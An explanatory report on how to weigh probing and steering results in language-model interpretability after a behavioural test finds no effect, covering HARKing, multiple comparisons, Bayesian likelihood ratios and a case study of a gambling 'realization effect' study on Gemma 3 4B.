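# Probing and steering after a null behavioural result in interpretability research

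## Behavioural tests, probes and steering

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Interpretability researchers study the numbers it computes along the way, hoping to explain or control what it does. Many studies begin with a behavioural test, in which researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the answers change. Sometimes they don't, or not in any consistent way. When the researchers then look inside the model, they often find a pattern that tracks the change in the prompt, or a way of altering the numbers that alters the answers. They must then decide how much such a finding is worth when the behavioural test showed no consistent effect. Psychologists and statisticians argued over the general form of this question long before anyone asked it about language models.

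### Inside the model

The program first cuts its input into tokens, which can be words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts the vectors based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the program converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

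A layer adds to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's original vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added:

*h*(layer ℓ) = *h*(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. The model's activations are the numbers in *h* and any others it computes while processing a text. The residual stream has a few hundred activations per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A token's state at a given layer is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Much of the work on probes and steering relies on the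 hypothesis that properties people care about, such as politeness or generosity, correspond at least roughly to directions.

### The three-stage study

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, give an example in which all the evidence agrees. They had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, play economic games. In one of these, the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player.

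The researchers first compared behaviour and found that instructions encouraging altruism led to larger gifts than instructions encouraging self-interest. They then collected altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas, averaged the layer 20 activations over each answer, and subtracted the non-altruistic average from the altruistic one to get a direction from "selfish" to "generous". Prompts that produced more generous play also produced activations further along this direction. Finally, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model was generating its answer, and the average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to as much as $55.

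The arithmetic behind the last two stages can be done by hand. Suppose a model has only two activations, *x* and *y*, and a researcher wants to know whether the weather in a story affects how much the model recommends betting. Two stories mention rain (condition A) and two mention sun (condition B). The last two columns show two rules that the later layers might use to turn the activations into a bet.

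| Story | Activations (*x*, *y*) | Score 3*x* + *y* | Bet if the rule is 10 + *x* + *y* | Bet if the rule is 10 − *x* + 3*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 1 | (4, 1) | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| Rain 2 | (2, 3) | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| Sun 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| Sun 2 | (−1, 0) | −3 | 9 | 11 |
| Average, rain | (3, 2) | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| Average, sun | (0, 1) | 1 | 11 | 13 |

The difference-of-means direction is the average under condition A minus the average under condition B:

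*v* = (3, 2) − (0, 1) = (3, 1)

The score in the third column is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of *v*. Every rain story scores above 6 and every sun story scores below 6, so checking whether 3*x* + *y* is greater than 6 works as a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of activations. Researchers more often use a program to find the weights by minimising errors on labelled examples, but the result is still a linear probe. They then test it on examples it was not trained on. A new rain story with activations (3, 0), for instance, would score 9 and be classified correctly. If the probe reliably classifies new examples correctly, the property is decodable.

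Steering uses the direction to change the activations:

*h* becomes *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the first sun story moves from (1, 2) to (4, 3), and its score jumps from 5 to 15, well into rain territory. A researcher can also remove the direction, by subtracting whatever part of *h* lies along *v*. That moves the same story to (−0.5, 1.5), where its score is zero.

The later layers determine whether the bet changes. Under the rule 10 + *x* + *y*, steering raises the bet from 13 to 17. Under the other rule, the bet stays at 15 whether the direction is steered or removed. The activations are the same in both cases, and the same probe scores perfectly in both.

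The last column shows the case that matters for the rest of the report. Average bets are identical in rain and sun, so the behavioural test finds nothing. The weather is still perfectly decodable, as expected given that the stories mention it, but steering along the decoded direction has no effect. This is because, when the later layers just take a weighted sum, steering with α = 1 shifts the output by exactly the difference between the two conditions' average outputs, which here is zero. Real layers do not just take a weighted sum, and researchers often steer with α much larger than 1, so steering can have an effect even where the prompts made no difference. That effect may, however, reflect a change in the activations that neither prompt produced.

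### What each stage can establish

A behavioural comparison can establish that a model's outputs differ between two sets of prompts, but not why they differ. For this reason, *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, treats tests on inputs and outputs as separate from the study of causes inside the network.

A successful probe establishes that information is present in a model's activations, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. They consider probes appropriate for "generating hypotheses for causal investigation", but not for claiming that a model uses the information a probe finds.

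Steering comes closer to supporting a causal claim because the researcher intervenes. If adding a direction to the model's activations consistently shifts a behaviour, Barez and colleagues accept that as evidence of causal influence. They do not consider it an explanation, because the intervention may disturb several features at once or affect the output by a route the model does not normally take.

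It also matters which output the researcher measures. When Sun and Zhang steered their model towards forgiveness, a second language model acting as a judge rated its answers as more forgiving in every game. Someone who read only these ratings would have reported a success, but in several of the games the model's actual choices became less forgiving. In one of them, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence while sending the other player smaller sums.

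None of these results can substitute for another, and some recent studies are designed to keep them separate. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), an audit of how language models handle geometric constraints, separates four questions: whether a simple probe can read the information, whether the information shows in behaviour, whether changing the activations has any influence, and whether that influence amounts to control.

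### When the behavioural test finds nothing

A test gives a null result when it finds no reliable difference between conditions. Researchers usually judge this by the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions did not truly differ. By convention, they treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. A higher value is not evidence that the conditions are the same because, as Halsey (2025) stresses in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. A high p-value can mean either that there is no difference large enough to matter or that there is one, but the measurements were too few or too noisy to reveal it.

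Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, illustrate this with heart rates in two small groups, where the comparison gives p = 0.28. That result alone does not show that heart rate is the same in both groups. If a gap of up to 3 beats per minute is too small to matter, an equivalence test can check whether the data rule out anything bigger. It tests separately against a true difference above +3 and one below −3, and only if the data reject both can the researcher say that any remaining difference is negligible. The small groups fail this test, so the data are inconclusive. In a second example, with many more measurements, the groups pass, although the difference is again non-significant. An ordinary significance test would not distinguish between the two cases.

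With language models, a shortage of data is often less of a worry than the choice of prompt and settings, because another thousand answers are easy to collect. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated tests of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. She varied the model family, the system prompt, the wording of the question, the handling of outliers and a few other things, producing 2,430 versions of nominally the same experiment. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A null or positive result from any single version is therefore weak evidence about the rest, which is why researchers ask whether an effect is robust, meaning whether it survives reasonable changes of this kind.

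### Confirmatory and exploratory work

Confirmatory research tests a claim fixed in advance, while exploratory research searches data for claims worth testing. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) describes exploration as the discovery of new questions for confirmatory work to answer, which is a legitimate role. The two can involve identical computations. A probe trained at layer 18 is confirmatory if the researcher named the layer, the property and the required accuracy beforehand, and exploratory if the researcher chose layer 18 because the signal looked good there.

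Exploratory findings cause problems when researchers trust them as much as confirmatory ones. Vaccaro cites a large psychology replication project published in 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but 36% of the replications did. Selective reporting and flexible analysis were among the main suspected causes.

### A finding in search of a hypothesis

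A study of a model's internals usually starts with a behaviour to explain. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from the observation that language models sometimes appear to show emotional reactions, and looked inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the reason. After a null behavioural result, there is no such behaviour to explain. If the researcher examines the activations anyway, and a probe succeeds or a steering vector has an effect, they then have to explain that finding. They might propose that the model represents the distinction but does not act on it, or that a later layer suppresses it. Such explanations are sometimes true, but the only evidence for them is the result that suggested them, and the paper may present the explanation as the study's subject from the start.

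Kerr's 1998 social psychology paper *HARKing* named this practice, using an abbreviation of "hypothesizing after the results are known". He defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. A later analysis, *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, distinguishes a variant in which researchers leave out a hypothesis they started with because the results failed to support it. A paper written around a post-null finding can easily do both, presenting the new hypothesis as the original one and omitting the behavioural one. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory produces overconfidence, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Kerr thought the harms of HARKing probably outweighed its benefits, but he conceded that the question was complex and called for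 research on it.

Honestly reporting the order of events prevents HARKing, but it doesn't solve the problem that Gelman and Loken (2013) describe in *The garden of forking paths*. Most people recognise that a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best one is fishing. Gelman and Loken think it is far more common for a researcher to run a single test, but one they wouldn't have chosen had the data looked different. They think this also makes p-values untrustworthy, because the choice of test depended on the data, even if the researcher can truthfully say "I only did one analysis".

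One of Gelman and Loken's examples is close to the interpretability case. A study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth found no overall relationship, but it did find a stronger correlation among men of high socioeconomic status and reported that as its result. Gelman and Loken call it completely reasonable to look at such interactions when the expected pattern fails to appear. They object to taking the resulting p-value at face value, because the researchers could have tested other interactions if this one had failed.

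A researcher who turns to a model's activations after a null behavioural result has more choices to make: the layer, the token position, the kind of probe, the size of the steering coefficient α, and the output to score. If the behavioural test had succeeded, the study might have ended with that test.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models share a human habit of taking different risks after a gain or loss is settled than while it is still on paper. The models' answers shifted with the framing, but not in the human pattern. Walsh and Barkett called the replication "ambiguous" and turned to the activations, where they found a signal they could decode but not use to control the model's bets reliably. They disclose this sequence, so readers can't accuse them of HARKing (presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it came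 first). Readers still have to ask how many other analyses of the activations were possible, and how often one of them would have produced a publishable result by chance.

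## Why a positive finding after a null is weak evidence

A probe or steering vector that works after a behavioural test has found nothing is weak evidence, and the argument for this has four steps. First, nobody has shown that the model behaves differently, so there may be nothing to explain. Second, the prompt states the condition, so the activations will usually encode it whether or not the model uses it. Third, a result that would appear in either case should barely change anyone's mind. Fourth, a researcher who tries enough layers, token positions and steering strengths will get some positive results by chance. These steps are not equally strong, and the first is the easiest to overstate.

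### Is there anything to explain?

The psychologist Ray Hyman, who spent decades investigating claims of psychic powers, often warned fellow sceptics not to explain something "until you are sure there is something to be explained", advice now known as Hyman's maxim. Skeptic's *History and Hyman's Maxim (Part One)* (2015) recounts a case that Hyman considered a clear example. In December 1972 a colonel at the US defence department's research agency phoned him about the performer Uri Geller. The colonel said that a ring had stood on end, split and bent itself into an S in a room full of scientists, without Geller touching it. When Hyman visited the next day and asked who had seen this happen, he learned that nobody had and that they had all heard the story from Geller. A sceptic who had tried to work out the trick before the visit would have been explaining an event that may never have happened.

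Fontenelle (1687) illustrated the same advice with a story in *Histoire des oracles*. In 1593 a rumour spread that a seven-year-old boy in Silesia had grown a golden tooth. A professor of medicine named Horst wrote that the tooth was partly natural and partly miraculous, and that God had sent it to console Christians oppressed by the Turks. Three more scholars wrote about it, two of them against each other. Then a goldsmith examined the tooth and found skilfully applied gold leaf. Fontenelle added that people's easy explanations of unreal things convinced him of human ignorance more than their inability to explain real ones.

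The real Horst did check the tooth before explaining it. According to Museum of Hoaxes' *The Boy with the Golden Tooth*, he had it tested with a touchstone, a dark stone on which gold leaves a visible streak, and the gold was genuine. He then wrote 145 pages attributing the tooth to an unusual alignment of the planets at the boy's birth. But a thin layer of gold leaves the same streak as a solid gold tooth, so the test would have come out positive either way. Probes have a similar weakness.

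In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena. A thermometer reading is data, and it depends on the thermometer, the sample and the person taking the reading. The melting point of lead is a phenomenon, a stable fact that many different readings can support, and it is what a theory of metals has to explain. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver added that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, which determines which parts belong to the mechanism. Someone explaining how a car moves and someone explaining why it is noisy would pick out different parts of the same engine. If a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations but has no behaviour to connect it to, it is hard to say what the direction is part of.

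Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply this thinking to language models. They base their argument on a 2017 one in neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists. They also borrow an example about fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that those signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow, local ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

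Friedman and Duede's main target is research that looks inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions. If a probe identifies which statements a model treats as true, the model might believe them or merely accept them for the task, as a lawyer accepts a client's story. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the context and the stakes and watching what the person does, because acceptance shifts with practical stakes and belief should not. A probe trained on labels of "true" and "false" is too coarse to make this distinction.

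Friedman and Duede doubt that even perfect access to a model's internals would be enough without behaviour observed across many settings. The opposing view, which they attribute to Goldstein and Levinstein, is that researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside. That is a decent reason to look inside, and Friedman and Duede agree that such work is worth doing. They don't discuss null results, but a null makes the difficulty worse. They object that researchers haven't studied the behaviour enough to know what they are explaining, and after a null, researchers have studied it and still have nothing to explain.

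However, a null result leaves open whether there is an effect, as the heart-rate example showed, and a model may respond in opposite directions to different prompts, so that the average hides both effects. Hyman's maxim therefore doesn't rule out looking at the activations. A researcher could also drop the behavioural question and simply study how the model represents the weather, for example. Decodability is then the phenomenon to explain, and the explanation is often very dull.

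### The prompt already contains the answer

Researchers often treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of what a model has learned. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked what follows if one takes the word "information" literally. On their account, a probe estimates the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*:

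*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the representation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In a study with equal numbers of rain and sun stories, the uncertainty about the weather is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Anyone who reads the story knows the weather for certain, so the story carries the full 1 bit.

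The activations can't carry more than that, because processing a signal never adds information about where it came from. This is the data-processing inequality. Nor do they carry less, provided that every text produces different activations. In that case someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the text and read off the weather. Putting the two together:

*I*(*T*; text) ≥ *I*(*T*; activations) ≥ *I*(*T*; text)

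The two quantities must therefore be equal. The derivation does not depend on how the model behaves. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would provide insights about language but none about the representations.

The proof assumes that no two texts share the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues considered this assumption mild because there are far more points in the activation space than possible sentences, although they ignored the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Later work has strengthened the case for it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a method guaranteed to recover the exact prompt from a model's internal states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, meets all the conditions for proving uniqueness. There is even a proof for transformers with random weights,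 so if an untrained model reads a story about rain, its activations will almost certainly contain information about the rain too.

In these models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to and including that token, so information about the weather is available to a probe only from the point where the story mentions it.

One objection is that nobody uses a perfect probe. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum, so when it succeeds, the information must be laid out in a simple way. Pimentel and colleagues conceded this, and thought future work should focus on how easily a probe can extract information rather than on how much there is. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) then introduced a measure that depends on the amount of training data. By this measure, processing can help, because a model may turn a sentence into a representation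 from which a learner with few examples can extract much more. With unlimited data and a flexible enough probe, the measure gives the 2020 result again.

So a linear probe's success shows something about the format of the information, but not whether the model uses it, and the model's processing may have contributed little to that format. Pimentel and colleagues tested this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in eleven languages. They compared BERT, a language model that takes the whole sentence into account, with fastText, which assigns each word the same vector wherever it appears. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39, so most of the information the probe found in BERT was also available from fixed word vectors. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better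 than fastText.

A study of rain and sun stories is an even easier case, since the words "rain" and "sun" are in the prompt. The argument is weaker for properties that the prompt only implies. For example, if no single word reveals that a character is lying, a linear probe that detects the lie has found something the model had to compute. Whether that information affects the model's behaviour is a separate question, which later experiments test directly.

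### Separating 400 prompts

There is also a geometric reason why probes succeed, and this one applies even to properties that mean nothing. A linear probe in *d* dimensions has *d* weights and a threshold, so it has *d* + 1 numbers to adjust. Suppose a researcher asks it to score exactly +1 on some prompts and −1 on the others. Each prompt then gives one equation:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b* = ±1

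With *d* + 1 prompts, there are as many equations as unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning they don't all lie in a lower-dimensional space, a solution exists for every choice of signs. With fewer prompts, there are infinitely many solutions.

The stories about the weather had two activations each, so a linear probe can separate any three of them that are not on a line, however they are grouped. For example, Rain 1 is at (4, 1), Rain 2 at (2, 3) and Sun 1 at (1, 2). If we arbitrarily group Rain 1 with Sun 1, the score 9 − *x* − 3*y* is 2 for both of them and −2 for Rain 2, so the probe "decodes" the meaningless grouping perfectly. A linear probe can fail with four points, because no straight line separates the two groups if the points form a square and opposite corners share a label.

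Now consider 400 prompts in a model with 4,096 activations per token, a common size. This gives 400 equations and 4,097 unknowns. As long as the points are in general position, a linear probe can perfectly fit any of the more than 10¹²⁰ ways to divide the prompts into two groups, even one chosen by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore guaranteed before the study begins. Using slightly more prompts than dimensions does not remove the problem. Thomas Cover's 1965 result implies that a linear probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can still perfectly separate half of all possible labellings of 8,194 points.

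Held-out data are the standard remedy, and they work well against this problem. If the labels were assigned by coin flips, nothing the probe learned will help with new prompts, and it should get about half of them right. Guessing would yield 60 or more correct answers on 100 new prompts only about 3% of the time, so a probe that gets 95 right has found a real regularity.

It is less certain what the regularity is. If all the rain stories, old and new, are slightly longer than the sun stories, a probe that measures length will pass the test. Friedman and Duede raise the same worry about probes for truth. True statements also tend to be reasonable, or widely believed by experts, and a probe could be tracking any of these properties. More prompts from the same source won't help, because the properties coincide there too. The researcher needs prompts that have one property without the other,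 such as long sun stories or popular falsehoods.

Held-out data also can't show that the model uses what the probe found. In the earlier betting example, a probe could classify any number of new stories correctly even if the average bet were the same in rain and sun.

### How far a successful probe should move a belief

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a successful probe is worth. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that, after the null, a researcher puts the chance that a representation of the weather drives the model's betting at 10%. If it does, a probe for the weather will succeed 98% of the time. If it doesn't, the probe will still succeed 95% of the time, because the weather is in the prompt. In 1,000 studies like this one, the average outcome would be:

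| | Probe succeeds | Probe fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation drives the behaviour | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Representation does not drive it | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 953 | 47 | 1,000 |

The probe succeeds in 953 studies, and the representation drives the behaviour in 98 of them, or about 10.3%. A successful probe should therefore raise the researcher's confidence that the representation drives the behaviour by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 10%.

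The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two success rates, called the likelihood ratio, which is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally probable under both hypotheses and is no evidence for either. To get from 10% to even odds, the researcher would need a ratio of 9, for example from a test that succeeds 90% of the time when the representation drives the behaviour and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A failed probe would have been more informative. Only 2 of the 47 failures come from studies in which the representation drives the behaviour, so the probability would drop from 10% to about 4%.

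Friedman and Duede want researchers to rely on what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed if it were false. With the invented numbers, a false hypothesis passes the probing test 95% of the time, so the test is not severe.

The 10% starting point should already take the null into account. Suppose the researcher began with a probability of one in three that the representation drives betting, and that the behavioural test comes out null 20% of the time if it does and 90% of the time if it doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 2, and the null multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, which gives 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. The finding inside the model would need a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to bring the probability back to one in three, but the probe's ratio is 1.03.

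The 95% figure is reasonable when the prompt states the condition in plain words, but much too high for a property the model has to infer. If a probe succeeded only 30% of the time in models that don't use such a property, a success would raise the probability from 10% to about 27%. That is real evidence, but the hypothesis would still be more likely false than true. Anyone who wants to argue that a post-null probe is informative should therefore estimate how often it would succeed in a model that doesn't use the property.

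### Searching through the settings

Unlike a probe for something in the prompt, a steering vector doesn't work almost automatically. The danger there is that the researcher can try so many versions of it. Imagine a model with 32 layers. The researcher adds the direction at each layer in turn, at 2 token positions and at 5 strengths, and tests each time whether the bets change:

32 × 2 × 5 = 320 tests

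If steering never has any effect, each test still has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so on average 16 of the 320 tests will be false positives. If the researcher also scores a second output, such as the model's self-rated riskiness, there will be 640 tests and about 32 false positives.

The chance of getting at least one false positive depends on whether the tests are independent. If they are, the chance that *n* tests all come out negative is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

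chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 tests that gives 64%. For 320 it gives a number so close to 100% that the difference doesn't matter.

Tests on the same model are rarely independent. Each layer adds to the running total it receives, so the activations at layer 18 are mostly the same as those at layer 17, and steering at a strength of 4 resembles steering at a strength of 5. Tests like these tend to succeed or fail together. To see what that does, suppose the 320 tests fall into 20 independent groups of 16, and that all the tests in a group always give the same result:

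| 320 tests with no real effect | Average number of false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 16 | Almost 100% |
| 20 independent groups of 16 identical tests | 16 | 64% |
| All identical | 16 | 5% |

The average stays at 16 false positives per study however correlated the tests are, because each test still has a 5% chance of producing one. Correlation only changes how the false positives are distributed across studies. If the tests are independent, nearly every study gets a moderate number, but if they are all identical, 19 studies in 20 get none and the other one gets 320.

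Correlation therefore makes a search less likely to produce any false positives, but makes those it does produce look much more convincing. In the middle row, a single unlucky group produces 16 significant results. If the tests were nearly identical, these are closer to one piece of evidence than to 16, but a researcher might report that the effect "holds across eight neighbouring layers and both token positions" and take this as confirmation.

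Searching also exaggerates the size of an effect. In 320 independent tests where no real effect exists, the largest apparent effect will typically be about three standard errors from zero (a standard error is the usual size of a chance fluctuation). If the paper describes only that setting, the effect will look significant and fairly large.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 320 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% however the tests are correlated, and it becomes more cautious the more they overlap. But it requires an honest count, and Gelman and Loken's warning applies here, since a researcher who runs one test after looking at the activations may have chosen it from hundreds without running the rest.

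### Does the order matter?

A reasonable objection is that the date on which someone collected evidence seems irrelevant to how strongly it supports a hypothesis. On this view, if a successful steering experiment would have been good evidence before the behavioural test, it should be equally good evidence afterwards.

Bayes' rule partly supports the objection. The researcher who began at one in three ends at 10.3% whichever result comes first, because multiplication doesn't depend on the order. If the probe comes first, the probability rises to about 34% and the null then lowers it to 10.3%, whereas if the null comes first, the probability falls to 10% and the probe then raises it to 10.3%.

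This works because the researcher was going to run both tests and report both results whatever happened. After a null, that is often untrue. In another example with invented numbers, two laboratories both start from a 10% chance that steering has a real effect. The first plans a single steering test at layer 18, which would detect a real effect 90% of the time and has a 5% chance of a false positive. It gets p = 0.03, which raises the probability of a real effect to 67%.

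The second laboratory finds no behavioural effect, so it prepares to try steering in up to 20 independent settings and writes a paper about the first one that works. That setting is also layer 18, with p = 0.03, so the two papers could contain the same graph. But the second laboratory had a 64% chance of getting a positive result even if steering never has any effect. Assuming, generously, that it was certain to detect a real effect, a reader who knows how the search worked should put the probability that the effect is real at about 15%.

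The difference comes from the selection, not from when the test was run. If the second laboratory publishes the results for all 20 settings, readers can account for the failures themselves, and the order no longer matters. The order also wouldn't matter if the laboratory had committed to layer 18 before seeing the behavioural data. It could then have run the test a year after the null, and its p = 0.03 would have been evidence as strong as the first laboratory's.

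## A case report: the realization effect in language models

Walsh and Barkett's gambling study, published in May 2026, began with a behavioural result they called ambiguous, followed by a successful probe and then a failed steering experiment. Because they reported all three results, readers can check what they would have believed if the study had ended earlier.

### Paper losses and realized losses

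A gambler who is losing but still sitting at the machine has a paper loss. Once they settle up and leave, the loss is realized. Earlier studies disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after losing, and Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that it depends on whether the loss has been realized. In the first experiment, people made four risky investments in a row. After the third, some of those who had lost money handed it over in cash, while others were only told their balance. Those who had handed over cash then invested less, while the others invested more.

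Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, explain this with a mental account that stays open until the money changes hands. Take a bet that wins €3 with probability 1/6 and otherwise loses €0.50, and suppose that losses weigh twice as much as gains. For someone whose account is closed, the bet is worth

(1/6) × 3 − (5/6) × 2 × 0.50 ≈ −0.33

so they should decline it. Someone who is €3 down with the account still open could wipe out the whole loss by winning, so the €3 counts double as well:

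(1/6) × 2 × 3 − (5/6) × 2 × 0.50 ≈ +0.17

The same bet is now attractive. It is also attractive to someone with a paper gain of €3, because a lost stake would only come out of their winnings and wouldn't count double. Its value to them is +0.08.

The human evidence is mixed. When Merkle and colleagues repeated Imas's experiment, the difference between the groups after losses was 16 cents, compared with 38 in the original, and was not statistically significant. After gains, the difference was 22 cents and significant. They found no effect with lotteries that lacked a small chance of a large win. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, studied slot machine records from a casino. Gamblers took more risk after gains and after losses within a visit. They took less risk after large losses on earlier visits, but gains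 and small losses on earlier visits made no difference.

Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024), in *A Clean Slate*, had online gamblers cash out of one simulated betting site and deposit the money in another. This reduced the bets of people without gambling problems, but had no significant effect on people who had such problems or were at risk of them. Since some groups of people don't show the realization effect, a language model that doesn't show it is not obviously different from people.

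### What the models did

Walsh and Barkett wrote gambling scenarios for 11 conditions and collected 54,450 responses from 25 models, an average of 198 per model in each condition. The models had to answer with two whole numbers, one for the wager in Swiss francs (CHF) and one for how much risk to take.

The answers clearly varied with the condition, but the direction of the differences did not robustly match the human pattern. This was a null result for the realization effect, although the wording did change the bets. That change needed explaining, and nobody had shown that the difference between paper and realized outcomes caused it in the way it does for people.

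Even a match with the human pattern would have been hard to interpret. In Imas's first experiment, people handed over real money, whereas a model only reads that an outcome is settled. Walsh and Barkett point out that a model could therefore produce the same pattern just by reacting to the wording.

### A direction that separates the prompts

To study activations, Walsh and Barkett used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. From 756 pairs of prompts, each with a realized and a paper version, they computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18. They then checked how often the realized prompt in a pair scored higher along this direction:

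| Prompts | Pairs | Average gap in score | Realized prompt scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the direction | 756 | 417 | 89.2% |
| Held out for validation | 756 | 413 | 91.1% |
| Held out for the behavioural analysis | 324 | 137 | 80.6% |
| New, written by DeepSeek | 28 | 444 | 92.9% |
| New, written by DeepSeek, behavioural | 12 | 123 | 75.0% |

The direction clearly generalises to prompts it was not built from, including some written by a model that wrote none of the originals. But the gap is only about a third as large on the behavioural prompts, which are the ones that matter for explaining bets. The last row is also very weak evidence on its own, since it is 9 pairs out of 12 and a fair coin would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

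Walsh and Barkett next tested whether the score predicted the bets. A difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 84 CHF in the wager, but this fell to 5 CHF once they controlled for the structure of the prompts. Prompts differ in many ways besides whether the outcome is settled, and any of these could affect both the score and the wager. If scenarios with higher scores also mentioned larger sums, for example, the score would predict wagers even if the model did not use it.

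Comparing the two prompts within each pair removes most such differences. If the model used the direction to decide how much to bet, the pairs with the largest gaps in score should tend to have the largest gaps in behaviour. The correlations for the two outputs were 0.072 and 0.001, and the larger one accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation.

### The paper that could have stopped at the probe

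If the study had ended with the held-out prompts and the raw link to wagers, its main finding might have been that Gemma 3 4B internally represents whether a gambling outcome has been realized, and that this representation generalises to new prompts and predicts how much the model bets.

Every part of that sentence would have been true, but it would have suggested two conclusions that the within-pair correlations don't support. Most readers would have concluded that the model uses the distinction when it bets, particularly if the paper also mentioned that the models' answers varied with the condition. They might even have taken the behavioural mismatch as a sign that the human effect was present inside the model but did not show in its answers.

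Leaving out the raw link would have made the sentence safer but not much more informative. The prompts state the condition, as the weather stories do, so a probe was likely to succeed anyway. Walsh and Barkett also acknowledge that the direction may track a broad contrast between open and closed situations. This could be tested with prompts on another subject, such as a finished and an unfinished conversation. If the direction separates those just as well, there is little reason to describe it in terms of gambling.

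### Twenty-five models and one set of activations

The behavioural result came from 25 models, but the activations came only from Gemma. If the models contributed equally, each supplied 2,178 of the 54,450 responses, or 4%. Gemma could therefore show a pattern that is absent from the pooled average, or the reverse.

Models can behave very differently in gambling tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play a slot machine with either a fixed stake or one they could revise each round. Letting models revise the stake raised the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 82% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 1% to 15% in Gemma-2-9B. The two increases average 45 percentage points, but neither model's increase is close to that, so someone who looked inside Gemma for the cause of a 45-point increase would be looking for an effect Gemma doesn't show.

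Activations from one model can explain that model's behaviour, but they can explain a pooled result only if the other models behave similarly for similar reasons. Walsh and Barkett recommend reading their pooled figures alongside checks on individual models, and they call replication in other models the most consequential extension of their work. Gemma's own behavioural result is therefore the place to start a study of its activations. Lee and colleagues worked in roughly this order, measuring the effect of betting freedom in each model separately before examining the activations of the two models whose internals they could access.

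### How much the steering null shows

The steering experiment avoids the pooling problem because it compares Gemma with itself. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The median change in the model's answers was zero at every strength they tried, and subtracting the direction produced no clear shift the other way. They made this failure the focus of the paper, writing that "the negative result is the contribution". They deserve credit for this, since a paper about the probe alone would probably have been easier to publish.

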